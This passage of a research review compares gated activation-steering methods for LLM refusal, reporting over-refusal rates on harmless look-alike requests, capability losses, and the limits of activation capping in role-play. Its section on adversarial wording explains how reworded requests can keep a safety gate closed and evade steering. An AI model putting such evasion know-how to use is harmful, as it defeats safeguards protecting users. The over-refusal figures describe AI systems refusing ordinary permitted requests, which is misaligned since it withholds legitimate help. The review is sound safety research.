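| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Refusal steering, no gate | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
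| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |

With CAST, both models kept almost all of their MMLU accuracy but refused many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This is probably because exam questions are far from the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, while the look-alikes are close to it. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the gate rarely misfires. CAST's mistakes came more from the structure of the request in Llama and more from alarming words in Gemma.

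AlphaSteer had the opposite problem in Gemma, where it spared nearly all the look-alikes but lost 10 points on MMLU. It also lost 10 points in Mistral 7B. Canesse and colleagues don't explain these losses, but a possible cause is the null-space constraint, which protects prompts that resemble the ordinary prompts in the calibration data. Every MMLU question came after five solved examples, and such prompts may use directions that short everyday instructions don't use. AlphaSteer would then treat part of the prompt's activation as a sign of malice.

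Lee and colleagues found that CAST stopped improving fairly soon as they added calibration examples of the same kind, so more data helps only if it is more varied. They also found that a gate works better for a distinctive category. When they reversed CAST's rule to make a model refuse everything outside one topic, the reversed rule worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which overlap more with other subjects.

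In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) add a check for unfamiliar inputs. They score how close a prompt's activation is to the examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and compare the score with those of familiar prompts they had set aside. If the examples offer little support for steering a prompt, the method weakens the steering or turns it off. They report that this largely preserved performance on unfamiliar tasks in four models.

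Switching a steer off when the activation is unfamiliar is a sensible default if the steer controls tone, but switching off a safety steer leaves the model unprotected against unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. An unfamiliar activation doesn't show whether the request is harmful, so the developer has to decide whether it is worse to steer on a harmless request or to fail to steer on a harmful one.

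### Adversarial wording

Gating the steering can let an attacker avoid it by rewording a request so that the gate doesn't open. In Sheng and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 7B with CAST resisted at least 91% of attacks for four of the seven kinds of disguise, but only 25% to 33% for the other three. For one of these three, the rate was the same as without any steering, which suggests that the gate never opened. An ungated refusal vector stopped every attack on that model, so the gate was probably the weak point.

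AlphaSteer resisted at least 88% of each kind of attack on the same model. But those attacks were not designed to defeat AlphaSteer, and someone who knew how it worked could look for wording that keeps an activation within the ordinary directions. Such wording may well exist, because Goyal and Daumé found that adversarially worded requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones. A gate based on those activations therefore has less information for detecting adversarial requests, which are the most important ones to catch.

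### Conflicts that remain when the gate is right

For the 100 requests that need steering in the earlier example, the gate lowers the average loss only from 20 points to 19, and that improvement comes from the five requests it missed. A gate makes conflicts between the steer and the task rarer, but when it opens, the two add together as before.

If a developer steers a coding model toward Python and adds a gate that opens on programming requests, a request for C++ will correctly open the gate, but the user will still get Python. Similarly, a toxicity gate should open when a moderator asks for a translation of an abusive message, but an accurate translation has to be abusive. The ideal gate in Yuan and Vlachos's experiment avoided this conflict because it opened only when the correct answer was "contradiction", so the steering always agreed with the correct answer.

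In the banana experiment, one prompt began what looks like a maths problem about a monkey that eats 20 bananas for breakfast and some more in the afternoon. The DSAS gate opened correctly, since the prompt was about bananas. But with the CAA vector, the continuation turned into fragments about numbers and a text file, and with another steering vector, the model wrote that the monkey ate cheese. Neither continuation was useful to someone who wanted the problem about bananas.

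Activation capping has the same difficulty with fiction. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular literary voice move a model away from the assistant end of the axis, as harmful personas do. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from that end, so capping pushes both back by a similar amount, although the demon gives more harmful replies. Capping still allows some role-play. In one test, a capped Qwen accepted the role of an insider-trading broker but steered the user toward legal alternatives. None of the four capability tests measures whether a capped model can still write a convincing villain.

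The capability tests of AlphaSteer, DSAS, GAPS and capping mostly use tasks where the steer should have little or no effect, such as exam questions and maths problems. They therefore measure how well a method avoids disrupting those tasks, but not how accurate the answers are when it steers as it should. The prompt-only vectors give some idea of that accuracy, because they act on every request, and they lower maths scores by 19 to 29 points. To measure the loss for a gated steer, a developer would have to collect requests that should trigger it and have checkable answers, and report accuracy on those separately.
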